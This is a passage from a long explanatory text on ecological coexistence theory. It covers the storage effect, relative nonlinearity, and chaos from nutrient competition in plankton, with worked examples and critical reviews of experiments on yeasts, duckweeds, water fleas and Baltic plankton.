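E_i is how good conditions are for the rare species, E_r is how good they are for the established one, and C is the strength of competition. Cov(E, C), the covariance of conditions and competition, is positive if competition tends to be strong when conditions are good. ζ (zeta) measures how competition changes the value of good conditions. It is negative if competition takes away more growth in good times than in bad times, and zero in a linear-additive model.

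For the fish, let E be the natural log of larvae per adult and C the natural log of larvae per gap. If a good year doubles the usual number of larvae and a bad year halves it, which gives the ratio of four to one, E lies 0.69 above or below its average. C rises and falls exactly with the established species' E, so the covariance of E and C for that species is 0.69² = 0.48. The rare species' covariance is −0.48. The factor ζ is minus the death rate times the survival rate, −0.1 × 0.9 = −0.09. The contribution is −0.09 × (−0.48 − 0.48), or about 0.086 per year. The exact growth rate is 0.092. The formula is slightly off because it assumes small fluctuations, and a fourfold difference is large.

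The storage effect requires a nonzero ζ, and a growth rate in which the environment multiplies the resource level has one automatically. The word "storage" suggests that a species needs seeds or long-lived adults to survive bad years, which Johnson and Hastings (2022) call imprecise in *Towards a heuristic understanding of the storage effect*.

### One resource and a switching environment

Christopher Klausmeier's defence of Hutchinson relies on such a growth rate. As Fox reported it in Oikos, two consumers compete for one resource in a closed system, where the resource bound up in dead consumers returns to the water at once. Both consumers die at the same rate m. The environment switches between two states, and each state gives a different consumer the faster uptake, by the same margin:

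dN₁/dt = N₁ (a₁(t) R − m)

dN₂/dt = N₂ (a₂(t) R − m)

R = S − N₁ − N₂

Here a₁ and a₂ are the uptake rates, S is the total amount of resource and N is the amount bound up in each consumer. Klausmeier simulated invasions at different switching speeds. When the environment switched very fast, one consumer excluded the other unless each had the advantage exactly half the time. At intermediate speeds the two coexisted stably, as long as neither had the advantage too much of the time. When switching was very slow, the consumer at a disadvantage became extremely rare before it gained the advantage. Klausmeier counted any population below a set threshold as extinct, so he recorded this as exclusion too.

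Fox was puzzled, because the model looked like a member of the linear-additive class, in which stable coexistence is impossible. He later added that he and Klausmeier had traced the discrepancy to a subtle non-additivity. The product of uptake rate and resource level supplies one. Subtracting one equation from the other, after dividing each by N, gives

d/dt ln(N₁/N₂) = (a₁(t) − a₂(t)) R(t)

The death rate cancels, but the resource level remains, and an advantage in uptake has a larger effect when the resource is plentiful. The timing of each species' advantage therefore matters.

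Suppose S = 3, m = 0.1 per day, and uptake is 0.2 for the favoured consumer and 0.1 for the other. An established consumer draws the resource down to 0.5 when it is favoured and lets it rise to 1.0 when it is not. A rare competitor is favoured when the resource is at 1.0, so it grows at 0.2 × 1.0 − 0.1 = 0.1 per day. In its bad spells the resource is at 0.5, and it shrinks at only 0.05 per day (0.1 × 0.5 − 0.1 = −0.05). If the spells are long and of equal length, its average growth rate is 0.025 per day. Its loss in bad times is smaller than its gain in good times even though neither species has a resting stage.

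All of this happens only if the resource has time to fall and rise. With these numbers, an established population takes about two to five days to adjust. If the environment switches every hour, the resource stays at 0.67, the level set by the average uptake rate. The rare species then experiences the same resource level in good and bad spells, so its gains and losses cancel.

| Length of each spell | Average resource when the established species is favoured / not favoured | Growth of the rare species (per day) | Smallest share of the time in which a species must be favoured | Low point of each species relative to the other when both persist |
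|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.67 / 0.67 | 0.0002 | 49.8% | nearly equal |
| 10 days | 0.60 / 0.81 | 0.010 | 43% | 7 to 10 |
| 100 days | 0.51 / 0.98 | 0.023 | 34% | roughly 1 to 30 |
| 600 days | 0.50 / 1.00 | 0.025 | 34% | 1 to several hundred million |

Fox's example of a 51-to-49 split therefore ends in exclusion with daily switching and in coexistence with ten-day spells. He conceded that Hutchinson probably had something like Klausmeier's model in mind. But he thought it at least as natural to read Hutchinson as describing a model in which relative growth rates fluctuate for unspecified reasons. In that model, the species with the higher long-run average growth rate always wins. Klausmeier's results also depend on average conditions, which Hutchinson had ignored.

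### How slowly conditions must change

In their paper on understanding the storage effect, Johnson and Hastings turn the question of pace into a formula. Let T_E be how long a spell of good or bad conditions typically lasts, T_EC how long the environment takes to affect competition, and k the rate at which the population returns to equilibrium. Dividing their covariance by the variance of the environment gives

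Cov(E, C) / Var(E) = T_E / [T_EC (1 + k T_E)]

With T_EC = 10 days and k = 0.2 per day, this value is 0.08 when spells last about a day, 0.33 when they last ten days and 0.48 when they last a hundred. It rises with the length of the spells because good conditions must last long enough to overlap with the competition they cause, but it never exceeds 0.5.

In the standard model of annual plants, a storage effect arises if the fraction of seeds that germinate varies from year to year, but not if the number of seeds per plant alone varies. This is because high germination crowds the field in the same season, while a large seed crop crowds it a year later, when conditions may have changed.

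Li and Chesson (2012), in *The effects of dynamical rates on species coexistence in a variable environment*, simulated consumers that feed on resources with their own dynamics and found that slow consumers favour coexistence. Hutchinson, by contrast, thought that slow-growing animals average over the seasons and so exclude each other. The decisive factor in the simulations was a fast resource, one that runs down as soon as consumption rises. In Klausmeier's model, the speeds of the consumers and the resource cannot differ, because the resource comes back only when consumers die.

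A slow resource can even reverse the effect. In *Negative storage effects and multiple stable states from delays in resource dynamics*, Li and Chesson (2016) simulated a seasonal environment in which resources ran down slowly. Good conditions and strong competition coincided more for a rare species than for a common one, probably because the shortage that a common species causes in its own season peaks later, during the rare species' season. Any species that became rare declined further, and whichever species arrived first excluded the rest. At intermediate resource speeds the species coexisted, but the first to arrive stayed more abundant. These effects were much weaker without regular seasons.

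Long runs of similar years can help or harm coexistence in random environments too. Schreiber (2021) showed that they produce a storage effect if the demographic rates that vary buffer population growth. Otherwise, they undermine coexistence, and may either speed exclusion or make the winner depend on chance.

Ecologists also disagree about what happens when the environment changes slowly. Li and Chesson (2016) attributed coexistence in Hutchinson's middle case to the storage effect. They argued that the effect keeps growing as the environment slows, so Hutchinson was wrong to expect exclusion when conditions change slowly. Johnson and Hastings replied that this follows only because the theory assumes infinitely large populations, which can always recover from a long bad spell. Real populations die out in such spells, and they concluded that "Hutchinson was right all along." The table above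 shows both results. Growth when rare is highest with 600-day spells, but each species then falls to a tiny fraction of the other's numbers. Whether it survives depends on how many cells the lake holds, which the invasion growth rate does not include.

All these results assume a stationary environment. Li and Chesson (2013), in *Responses to changing environment*, added lasting trends to a model of consumers and resources. A trend that widens the difference between the amounts of resource two species need to maintain themselves favours exclusion, as in the linear-additive case. But if the trend also lowers their average requirement, the covariance between environment and competition becomes stronger, which can outweigh the growing difference and strengthen coexistence. This result comes from one model and requires species that already differ in when they consume resources, so it does not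 show that change protects weaker competitors in general.

A trend also makes the test harder to apply. Johnson and Hastings point out that an invasion growth rate is an average over a fixed pattern of conditions, which doesn't exist under strong one-way change. They consider the method usable if conditions change much more slowly than the populations do. Algae probably recover from rarity within a couple of years, while climate change takes decades to affect them noticeably, so we can ignore the climate trend as long as we claim nothing about the distant future.

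### Growth curves that cross

Relative nonlinearity requires only a fluctuating resource and two species whose growth curves differ in shape, even if good conditions come at the same time for both. In the earlier example of two algae that compete for phosphate, A has the higher maximum growth rate, and B needs less phosphate to reach half of its own maximum. Their curves cross at 1.0 µmol/L, where both grow at 0.5 per day. B grows faster below that concentration, and A grows faster above it. Ecologists call a species like B a gleaner and one like A an opportunist.

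B's curve flattens early, so high phosphate helps it only a little, while low phosphate hurts it a lot. A's curve keeps rising, so A benefits more when phosphate is high. The table compares constant phosphate with phosphate that spends half the time at each of two levels. In every row, the established alga's average growth equals its loss of 0.3 per day.

| Established alga | Phosphate (µmol/L) | Average growth of the rare alga | Net of the loss of 0.3 |
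|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.20, constant | A: 0.17 | −0.13 |
| B | 0.02 and 2.0 | A: 0.34 | +0.04 |
| A | 0.43, constant | B: 0.41 | +0.11 |
| A | 0.20 and 0.76 | B: 0.39 | +0.09 |
| A | 0.02 and 1.38 | B: 0.29 | −0.01 |

The gleaner excludes the opportunist when phosphate is constant, but the opportunist excludes the gleaner when phosphate swings widely regardless of which alga is established. The two coexist if the swings are wide when the gleaner is common and mild when the opportunist is common, because each then creates the conditions that suit the other.

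Whether gleaners and opportunists can coexist depends on what makes the resource fluctuate, according to Johnson and Hastings's survey of coexistence theory. The two species can coexist if the gleaner alone causes the resource to cycle, as covered in the next section, or if the resource's supply fluctuates. But if the environment causes random variation in the resource's own growth, the fluctuations are smaller when the resource's average level is lower. The gleaner keeps that level lower than the opportunist does, so it dampens the fluctuations and undermines coexistence.

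For a fluctuating supply, they argue that the gleaner's growth curve is always flatter than the opportunist's at the level where each holds steady, so the gleaner is slower to use up a surplus. The two algae here are an exception, because at those levels the curve of B, the gleaner, has a slope of 0.75 and A's has a slope of 0.49. Whether a gleaner widens the swings therefore has to be worked out case by case.

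Both mechanisms let more species coexist than there are resources, up to a limit. For the storage effect, Johnson and Hastings calculate the maximum as the number of limiting resources times the number of distinct states of the environment. Two nutrients and four seasons would support at most eight species, far fewer than the dozens in a lake, though weather and light provide more than four states. For relative nonlinearity, the limit rises roughly with the square of the number of resources, but Johnson and Hastings do not know how to build a concrete model that reaches it.

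### Yeasts, duckweeds, water fleas and wild plants

Letten, Dhami and colleagues (2018), in *Species coexistence through simultaneous fluctuation-dependent mechanisms*, tested both mechanisms with four yeasts that live in flower nectar. The yeasts compete for amino acids, and sugar puts them under osmotic stress. The team first grew each yeast alone, in 1,152 cultures, at 10, 30 and 50 per cent sucrose and a range of amino acid concentrations, and used the growth curves to predict the outcome for each of the six pairs. They then grew the pairs together for 24 days in ten-microlitre drops. Every two days they moved a fifth of each drop into fresh nectar, as a pollinator might. The sucrose level either stayed the same or switched between 10 and 50 per cent.

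The model predicted that no pair would coexist at any constant sucrose level, but that two pairs would when the level switched. The experiments agreed with the predictions in 83 per cent of cases. *Metschnikowia koreensis* excluded *M. reukaufii* in all four replicates at both 10 and 30 per cent sucrose, and the two coexisted in three of four replicates when the level switched. In a repeat with eight cultures, both species were present in all of them on day 16 but in only four on day 24. The other pair predicted to coexist did not, because *M. gruessii* eliminated *Starmerella bombicola*. Coexistence of the first pair in seven of twelve cultures is encouraging, but it does not show that coexistence would have lasted much beyond 24 days.

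In the model, the pair that did coexist needed both mechanisms, because *M. reukaufii* could recover from rarity only with the storage effect and *M. koreensis* only with relative nonlinearity. But when Letten and colleagues rescaled the established species' growth, as the theory recommends, *M. reukaufii* no longer needed the storage effect, although that effect still accounted for almost a quarter of its growth when rare.

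Armitage and Jones (2019), in *Negative frequency-dependent growth underlies the stable coexistence of two cosmopolitan aquatic plants*, chose two duckweeds that seemed to be a classic example of the storage effect. *Spirodela polyrhiza* makes dormant buds that overwinter in the mud, and it tolerates more heat than *Lemna minor*, which grows faster at most other temperatures. They put 100 plants in each flask, with each species making up 5, 50 or 95 per cent, and kept the flasks at six constant temperatures from 10 to 35 °C for 28 days. In a second experiment, they kept 40 communities for 103 days at a temperature that changed by one degree a day between 3 and 37 °C.

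*Lemna* and *Spirodela* both grew faster when rare, to about the same degree under constant and fluctuating temperatures. Competition within each species was more than 1.5 times as strong as competition between them. Armitage and Jones built a model from these measurements and removed one difference between the species at a time. Removing the dormant buds or matching the species' responses to temperature changed little, but *Spirodela* could no longer recover from rarity when competition within and between species was equally strong. The storage effect for *Spirodela* was close to zero everywhere because the two species responded too similarly to temperature. For *Lemna*, it contributed up to half of the growth when rare in some climates. Fluctuations did allow the species to coexist at average temperatures down to about 0 °C, rather than only above 10 °C.

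So the traits an ecologist would have pointed to in the field did not keep the species together. Armitage and Jones could not say what did, since both plants take up nitrogen and phosphorus almost identically. They did not test the result in ponds.

In *The effect of environmental variation on stable coexistence of competitors*, Einum, Burton and colleagues (2026) kept two water fleas, *Daphnia magna* and *D. pulex*, in 46 jars, each with both species, for 55 or 69 days. The temperature stayed at 17 °C, shifted weekly between 14 and 20 °C, or shifted weekly between 10 and 24 °C. *D. pulex* outnumbered *D. magna* in all three treatments, but by less as the swings grew. The team fitted competition equations to the counts and drew 500,000 sets of coefficients from the range of uncertainty. The conditions for stable coexistence held in 91 per cent of the draws at constant temperature, 97 per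 cent with small swings and 99.9 per cent with large ones. The species would most likely have coexisted at a constant temperature too, so fluctuation mainly made coexistence more certain. The estimates suggest that it did so by strengthening competition within *D. pulex* and weakening the effect of *D. magna* on *D. pulex*. Each species came from a single clone.

The greenhouse study of rainfall in Guangdong found a larger contrast, with seven pairs of species coexisting under variable rain and two under constant rain. Wei Lin and Chengjin Chu of Sun Yat-sen University, who described the study in the Journal of Ecology Blog, used eight annual plant species from old fields and based the four rainfall patterns on 120 years of local records. The patterns were dry throughout, wet throughout, dry after a flood, and dry before a flood.

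Lin and Chu then removed one kind of variation at a time from their fitted model. When they held the strength of competition between species constant, four of five coexisting pairs no longer coexisted (the post does not explain why it counts five pairs here and seven earlier). When they held each species' direct response to rain constant, no pair's outcome changed. They call the mechanism relative nonlinearity in interaction strength. Unlike in the crossing curves above, the rain itself changes how strongly the plants compete. They also warn that future rainfall may go beyond the historical range, and that more variability will not necessarily help.

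### Objections to the framework

Johnson and Hastings, who support the approach, say that the invasion test "doesn't work" as a general criterion. Some species cannot grow from very low numbers, for example because individuals fail to find mates, but persist once they are common. These species fail the test even though they coexist with others. An invader can also pass the test, increase, change the community and then lose to the species it invaded. With three or more species, the test can be impossible to apply. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, all three may persist together, but removing A leaves B to eliminate C, so there is no community of B and C into which A could be reintroduced. Johnson and Hastings still use invasion growth rates as a rough guide because such cases seem uncommon, though they admit that the evidence for this is thin.

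A positive invasion growth rate also does not guarantee that a species recovers, because chance can eliminate a small population first. By one approximation, the probability that a single individual founds a lasting population is about twice the invasion growth rate divided by the variance due to chance in individual births and deaths. For algae with a rate of 0.01 per day and a variance of 1 per day, a single cell has a 2 per cent chance of founding a lasting population, and a group of a hundred cells has a chance of about 87 per cent.

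Researchers also disagree about whether a larger invasion growth rate means safer coexistence. Pande and colleagues argued in 2020 that only the rate's sign matters, and gave examples in which a higher rate goes with earlier extinction. Stronger fluctuations can raise a rare species' average growth rate but also bring its population close to zero more often. Johnson and Hastings accept that the sign matters most, but in their formula the chance of recovery rises with the rate. In models, persistence is often longest at intermediate levels of variation.

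The usual way to split the rate into mechanisms multiplies the established species' growth by scaling factors. These have no unique value when there are more established species than limiting factors, and they can greatly change the size of the other terms. The choice of scaling factors altered the conclusion about *M. reukaufii*. Johnson and Hastings recommend correcting only for differences in generation time.

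They criticise field and laboratory applications most sharply for their statistics. Most studies report the mechanisms for a single best-fitting set of parameters, although they are nonlinear functions of those parameters and can change sign within the range of error. Most also rely on one model, usually a simple one. Einum and colleagues did carry the uncertainty in their coefficients through to the result, but they used only one form of the competition equations. Lin and Chu's post gives no margin of error for the numbers of coexisting pairs, so it is hard to tell how reliable the difference between seven and two is.

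## Oscillations and chaos produced by competition itself

In the models of the last section, fluctuations usually came from the weather or the season. Competition itself can also produce them. The theorem that one resource supports only one species holds for a non-living resource such as phosphate, but it fails if the resource is a living population that can rise and fall. When species compete for three or more nutrients, their abundances can fluctuate indefinitely even though the nutrients are non-living.

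### Two consumers and one prey

Armstrong and McGehee simulated two consumers that eat the same prey. Without consumers, the prey grows to a ceiling of 300 units. If R is the amount of prey, the growth rates per individual in their example are

consumer 1: 0.15 R/(R + 50) − 0.10

consumer 2: 0.00099 R − 0.11

Consumer 1's growth levels off when prey is plentiful because it cannot eat any faster, while consumer 2's growth keeps rising linearly with prey. Consumer 1 needs 100 units of prey to maintain its population and consumer 2 needs about 111, so consumer 1 would win if the amount of prey stayed constant.

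The prey population fluctuates when consumer 1 is common. The consumers are already nearly full, so if the prey increases slightly, each consumer eats a smaller fraction of it and the prey increases further. The consumers then multiply on the surplus, eat the prey down and starve until the prey recovers. In this model, the steady state is unstable if consumer 1 needs less prey than half the difference between the ceiling and the half-saturation constant. Here, half the difference is (300 − 50)/2 = 125, and consumer 1 needs only 100.

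Swings in the prey help consumer 2. Suppose, for simplicity, that the prey spends half its time at 50 units and half at 250.

| Amount of prey | Growth of consumer 1 | Growth of consumer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 100, constant | 0 | −0.011 |
| 111, constant | +0.003 | 0 |
| 50 and 250, half the time each | 0 | +0.039 |

Consumer 1 has zero average growth as the prey fluctuate, but the average of 150 units of prey is more than consumer 2 needs, so consumer 2 increases when rare. As consumer 2 becomes common, it steadies the prey because it eats the same fraction of them whatever their number, and steady prey favours consumer 1. This is a case of relative nonlinearity, in which each consumer creates conditions that favour its competitor. Coexistence here requires both a curved growth response and a prey cycle. If both consumers' growth rates rose linearly with prey, or if the amount of prey stayed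 constant, the average amount of prey would equal what the established consumer needs in constant conditions, and the other could not invade.

Koch had found a similar case by computer simulation in 1974, with two consumers whose feeding rates both level off when food is abundant. Zicarelli then proved in 1975 that any number of species can persist on one living resource. These results show that such coexistence is possible, but not how often real consumers have the parameter values it requires.

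Abrams, Brassil and Holt (2003), in *Dynamics and responses to mortality rates of competing predators undergoing predator–prey cycles*, explored the same model more widely. The two consumers can coexist even when their prey requirements differ greatly. In one chaotic run, both persist although the consumer with straight-line growth needs 34 per cent of the prey's ceiling to hold steady and its competitor needs 19 per cent. Most often the two consumers rise and fall together, with a correlation between 0.8 and 1, so an ecologist looking for species that take turns would miss these cases. Under other parameters, one consumer slowly replaces the other while the prey hardly changes, until the prey suddenly starts to cycle again and their positions reverse.

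Abrams and his co-authors thought the mechanism might be fairly common, since many species' populations cycle and the model allows coexistence over a wide range of requirements. But they reported that the literature contained no well-supported example. They hoped the model's unusual responses would help ecologists find one. For example, a higher death rate for one consumer can reduce the numbers of its competitor, whereas the competitor's numbers rise when the two species divide up their food.

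This mechanism could apply to the animals that graze on plankton, but algae compete for dissolved nutrients, and a single dissolved nutrient cannot start such a cycle. Armstrong and McGehee got round this with four nutrients. Three species compete for three of them and cycle, and the cycle acts like changing seasons for any number of species that live on the fourth. They built this system as a proof of principle, and suspected but had not proved that three nutrients, or even two, would be enough.

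### Three algae that pass the lead round

Mathematicians had known since the 1970s that the Lotka–Volterra equations can produce oscillations with three competitors, and by 1982 they had found chaos with four. But those equations do not specify what the species compete for, so they are little help in predicting which real species would behave this way.

Jef Huisman and Franz Weissing, two Dutch theoretical ecologists, answered that question in *Nature* in 1999 with a standard model of algae in flowing water. According to Scientific American's *Who Will Win?*, Huisman tried the model on a whim with three species competing for three nutrients. He knew from Weissing's work on natural selection that three types can displace one another in a cycle, as in rock, paper, scissors. He found oscillations easily, and was surprised that nobody had found them ten or twenty years earlier.

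The model has n species and k nutrients:

dN_i/dt = N_i (μ_i − m_i)

dR_j/dt = D (S_j − R_j) − (c_j1 μ_1 N_1 + … + c_jn μ_n N_n)

μ_i = the smallest of r_i R_1/(K_1i + R_1), …, r_i R_k/(K_ki + R_k)

N_i is the abundance of species i, μ_i its growth rate and m_i its loss rate. R_j is the concentration of nutrient j. Fresh water containing nutrient j at concentration S_j flows in at a rate D, and used water flows out at the same rate. Each unit of species i contains an amount c_ji of nutrient j, so the species removes that much from the water for each unit it grows. The third line applies the rule Tilman found in his algae, that growth depends only on the scarcest nutrient. Each of its terms is a Monod curve with maximum growth rate r_i and half-saturation constant K_ji.

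In one of Huisman and Weissing's examples, every species has a maximum growth rate of 1 per day and a loss rate of 0.25, so its R* for a nutrient is a third of its half-saturation constant. All three nutrients flow in at a concentration of 10.

| | Species 1 | Species 2 | Species 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nutrient 1: R* / content | 0.33 / 0.10 | 0.25 / 0.20 | 0.08 / 0.15 |
| Nutrient 2: R* / content | 0.08 / 0.15 | 0.33 / 0.10 | 0.25 / 0.20 |
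| Nutrient 3: R* / content | 0.25 / 0.20 | 0.08 / 0.15 | 0.33 / 0.10 |

Suppose species 1 is alone. It contains more of nutrient 3 than of the others, so nutrient 3 becomes limiting first and settles at 0.25, while 5.1 units of nutrient 1 and 2.7 of nutrient 2 remain. Species 2 needs only 0.08 of nutrient 3, so a small population of it grows at 0.25 per day. Species 3 needs 0.33, so it declines at 0.05 per day.

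Species 2 takes over, but it uses nutrient 1 most heavily and draws it down to 0.25, which is too little for species 1 but more than enough for species 3. When species 3 leads, it depletes nutrient 2. Species 1 needs the least of that nutrient, so it returns. The system never settles into a steady state because whichever species leads creates a shortage that another species tolerates better.

### What decides between coexistence, cycles and exclusion

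Each of the algae above consumes most heavily the nutrient for which its need is intermediate. Huisman and Weissing showed in *Biological conditions for oscillations and chaos generated by multispecies competition* (2001) that this pattern determines the outcome of competition. The next table keeps the three values of R* from the example and changes only which nutrient each species consumes most.

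| Each species consumes most of the nutrient it needs | Level to which an established species draws that nutrient | Growth of the two others when rare (per day) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| at the highest level | 0.33 | +0.32 and +0.06 | Stable coexistence |
| at the intermediate level | 0.25 | +0.25 and −0.05 | Oscillation |
| at the lowest level | 0.08 | −0.15 and −0.17 | Whichever species gets established first wins |

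In the top row, each species mainly limits its own growth. In the bottom row, each species depletes a nutrient to a level at which no competitor can live. The simulations with four species on four nutrients and five species on five nutrients often showed the same pattern, with oscillations or chaos in the middle case.

Even in the middle row the species may not persist. Species 1 loses the lead to species 2, shrinks until species 3 takes over, and then has to recover. Whether it fully recovers depends on how fast species decline after losing the lead and how fast they rise again. By Hutson and Law's criterion, the species persist if the product of the three invaders' growth rates exceeds the product of the three rates of decline. In the example, the products are 0.25³ (0.0156) and 0.05³ (0.0001). The first is much larger, so the cycle settles to a constant rhythm and no species comes near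 extinction.

If the three values of R* were 0.20, 0.25 and 0.40, invaders would increase at only 0.044 per day, while a species that had lost the lead would decline at 0.078 per day. The species would still take turns in the lead, but each turn would last about 1.76 times as long as the one before, because a species that has declined for longer takes longer to recover. Mathematicians call this a heteroclinic cycle. The table shows the cycle in a lake of a billion litres with a million cells per litre of the leading species, assuming the first turn lasts sixty days.

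| Turn | Length (days) | Cells left of the species that last held the lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 9.5 trillion |
| 2 | 106 | 280 billion |
| 3 | 186 | 560 million |
| 4 | 326 | 10,000 |
| 5 | 574 | less than one |

The cycle continues forever in the equations, but in the lake a species disappears in less than three and a half years, which breaks the cycle. Huisman and Weissing acknowledge this and add that chance decides which species disappears first. Armstrong and McGehee had warned of the same problem in 1980. In a three-species cycle that May and Leonard published in 1975, an absent species can always invade the community that the other two form, yet every species repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to extinction.

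### More species than nutrients

Huisman and Weissing then added species to the cycle one at a time. In one run, six species persisted on three nutrients, with oscillations too small to distinguish from noise in field data. In the example above, nine species persisted on the three nutrients, with large oscillations.

With five species on five nutrients, the abundances changed irregularly and never repeated, though the total mass of algae stayed nearly constant. Runs that started from almost identical abundances slowly drifted apart until they no longer resembled each other. This is chaos, in which change follows fixed rules but small initial differences grow until long-run prediction fails. Seven more species could join these five, and all twelve persisted on the five nutrients in simulations of more than 250,000 days, or nearly 700 years.

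Nine species on three nutrients is only three times the equilibrium limit, and twelve on five is only 2.4 times. According to Scientific American, an average tablespoonful of lake or ocean water holds about fifty times as many species as the theory allows.

Chaos also depends on the traits of the species. Huisman and Weissing varied only the half-saturation constant of species 1 for the nutrient that most limits it. When the constant was below 0.2, species 1 excluded all the others. Between 0.24 and 0.35, the species fluctuated chaotically. Above 0.4, the five species oscillated mildly or settled to stable coexistence. Huisman and Weissing considered the chaotic range broad enough for real species to fall into it, and found that chaos generally appears when each species is an intermediate competitor for the nutrients that most limit it.

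Chaos can also be temporary. In a later paper, in the *American Naturalist* of May 2001, they let five species compete for three nutrients as two trios with one species in common. Dominance rotated within one trio for a while, then switched to the other. When the trios were very different, one eventually eliminated the two species found only in the other, and the survivors then cycled among themselves. A change of 0.002 per cent in one species' starting abundance could determine which trio survived. According to *Scientific American*, they ran 160,000 contests to map the outcomes and 160,000 more over a narrower range, and found that the boundary between the two sets of winners looked equally intricate at 25 times the magnification.

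These contests took about 1,000 days to decide. Huisman worried that winter, which kills most of the algae every year, would restart them long before they finished.

### Are such communities rare?

Huisman and Weissing carefully chose their species' traits. When Huisman chose traits more freely, he told Scientific American, most sets of parameters gave a "worthless species" that could not survive, and some gave a superspecies that eliminated the species already present. Schippers and colleagues raised this as an objection in 2001. They assigned traits to their model species at random and concluded that communities with more species than nutrients would be unusual.

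Huisman, Johansson and colleagues (2001), in *Towards a solution of the plankton paradox*, replied that the result depends on how one assembles the community, and that it changes if new species arrive at different times and vary more widely in their physiology. The first condition is sensible, because species do reach lakes one after another, and each newcomer meets a community that competition has already sorted. The second holds only if real algae vary that widely, which researchers would have to measure.

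Kenitz, Williams and colleagues at the University of Liverpool later tested the argument on a larger scale. In *The paradox of the plankton: species competition and nutrient feedback sustain phytoplankton diversity* (2013), they ran Huisman and Weissing's model of five species and five nutrients with half-saturation constants drawn at random from three ranges, 1,000 times for each range. Each run covered 50,000 days.

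| Outcome | Constants between 0.2 and 0.23 | Between 0.2 and 0.5 | Between 0.1 and 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One species dominant | 47% | 32% | 19% |
| Oscillations | 17% | 40% | 45% |
| Chaos | 14% | 12% | 17% |
| Oscillations or chaos, not distinguishable | 22% | 16% | 19% |

More than half of the runs kept fluctuating for each of the three ranges, but this answers Schippers less well than it appears to, because the draws were not wholly random. Kenitz and colleagues arranged the constants so that each species was the best competitor for exactly one nutrient, and they kept the nutrient contents that Huisman and Weissing had chosen. These choices favour cycles in which dominance passes from one species to the next. The percentages therefore apply to communities that already have the right structure, and give little indication of how often such communities arise. The first row also includes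 some runs in which one species dominated at a time but the dominant species changed, as in a heteroclinic cycle.

Huisman had told Scientific American that chaos appears "if all species are more or less equal competitors." But similarity alone does not produce chaos. In the Liverpool runs, the narrowest range of constants gave the most cases of dominance by one species. Huisman's statement may be consistent with this result, since species can be about equal overall and still differ considerably in which nutrient they need most.

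The group then tested the effect of species arriving from outside by adding three random species to the five residents roughly every month for a year, 36 in all. When the residents fluctuated chaotically, 20 to 30 species were still present three months after the last arrival. After a year there were 10 to 15, and after two years fewer than five in most runs. The results were much the same when the residents oscillated regularly. When one species dominated from the start, the excess species lasted only about six months. The chaos sometimes ended abruptly, without any disturbance, and the weaker species then died out.

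So most of the excess species in these runs were going extinct, and chaos only delayed this. The twelve species that coexisted for 250,000 days show that permanent coexistence is possible in the model, but a random newcomer seldom achieves it. Kenitz and colleagues, however, concluded that oscillations and chaos help to sustain more species than there are nutrients when new species keep arriving. Their results support this, but the extra species depend largely on the arrivals, so the explanation drops the assumption of a self-contained community as well as that of equilibrium.

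### The supply of nutrients and the make-up of cells

The Liverpool group also showed that the dynamics depend strongly on two details of the equations. One is the term D(S_j − R_j), which supplies a nutrient faster when it is scarce. They replaced it with D(S_j − αR_j) and varied α between 0 and 1. With α = 0.2, single species dominated one after another in long, regular turns. The turns became shorter as α rose, and near α = 1 all five species were present at once and fluctuated chaotically. The turns are probably long at small α because little unused nutrient flows out, so large reserves build up and the dominant species takes a long time to exhaust them.

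They also recorded the nutrient supply of a chaotic run that they had briefly disturbed, then replayed it to the same species. The replayed supply was almost identical to that of the undisturbed chaotic run, but it no longer responded to the algae. The chaos disappeared, and single species dominated in turn for longer and longer periods. But when the supply responded with a delay of one day, all five species kept fluctuating. The chaos therefore depends on the supply responding to the algae, though the response can be slightly delayed.

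This reaction is realistic for a laboratory vessel with a constant flow of water. The same is true where nutrients diffuse up from deeper water, because diffusion is faster when the surface water contains fewer nutrients. But wind, currents and the deepening of the mixed surface layer also bring nutrients up, whether or not the algae have used up the last supply. Kenitz and colleagues therefore expect competition to cause chaos mainly in isolated waters with weak mixing, such as the deep layer of algae that forms under the calm subtropical ocean in summer.

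The outcome also depends on c_ji, the nutrient content of the cells. If all species have the same content, they deplete the nutrients in the same proportions, and the same nutrient runs out whichever species dominates. The species with the lowest R* for that nutrient then wins, as it would with a single resource. When the group increased the differences in content step by step, exclusion gave way to oscillations and then to chaos. Resolving the debate over the paradox therefore depends partly on measuring how much cell composition differs between algal species, and whether species really consume the most of the nutrients for which they have intermediate requirements.

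### Six years of Baltic plankton in the laboratory

The best-known evidence that real plankton can be chaotic, and not just plankton in equations, comes from an experiment that Benincà, Huisman, Heerkloss and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2008. Heerkloss had taken a food web from the Baltic Sea into the laboratory. It contained bacteria, several species of phytoplankton, animals that graze on them, animals that hunt the grazers, and others that feed on dead matter. He kept it under constant conditions for more than 2,300 days and counted each species twice a week.

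Under these constant conditions, the abundances varied by several orders of magnitude. The team estimated each species' Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which small differences grow. A positive exponent is a sign of chaos, and the exponents were positive for every species and of similar size. At a rate of 0.05 per day, for example, a 20 per cent error in a count grows to about 90 per cent after thirty days. Forecasts from the data were useful for 15 to 30 days, only slightly longer than a local weather forecast.

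The experiment is good evidence that a diverse plankton community can persist for years without a stable equilibrium, even when no changes in the weather drive its fluctuations. Earlier demonstrations of chaos were short and used simple combinations of species assembled by the experimenters. In 2005, for example, Becks and colleagues showed chaos in a microbial food web in a flow-through vessel, where the outcome depended on how fast nutrients arrived.

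The Baltic experiment is weaker evidence for Huisman and Weissing's answer to the paradox. Their model contains only algae and nutrients, but the Baltic food web also contained grazers and predators, which can cause cycles and chaos on their own. The team traced the different rhythms in the data to different interactions between the species, and a 2009 paper on the same food web describes coupled oscillations of predators and prey. Predators also count as limiting factors, so a community that includes them may have no more species than the theorem allows at equilibrium. The species persisted while they fluctuated, but without a comparison food web that did not fluctuate, the experiment cannot show that the fluctuations kept any of them alive.

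In 2003, Scheffer and colleagues reviewed the answers to the paradox in *Why plankton communities have no equilibrium*. They listed fluctuating weather and the eddies and fronts of the open ocean as factors that let more species coexist, and presented the theoretical work on the plankton's own dynamics as perhaps the most exciting answer. Their title overstates the theory, because in Huisman and Weissing's model a species that is a strong enough competitor for its scarcest nutrient still eliminates all the others and brings the community to equilibrium.

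A direct test would need algae without grazers, a constant supply of at least three nutrients, and measurements of each species' nutrient needs and contents before competition starts. The model could then predict the order in which the species become dominant. Huisman said in 2001 that testing even the basic prediction of oscillations would take a lot of groundwork and then daily measurements. The ecologist Steve Hubbell thought that resolving such questions would take decades.

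## Patchy water and incomplete mixing

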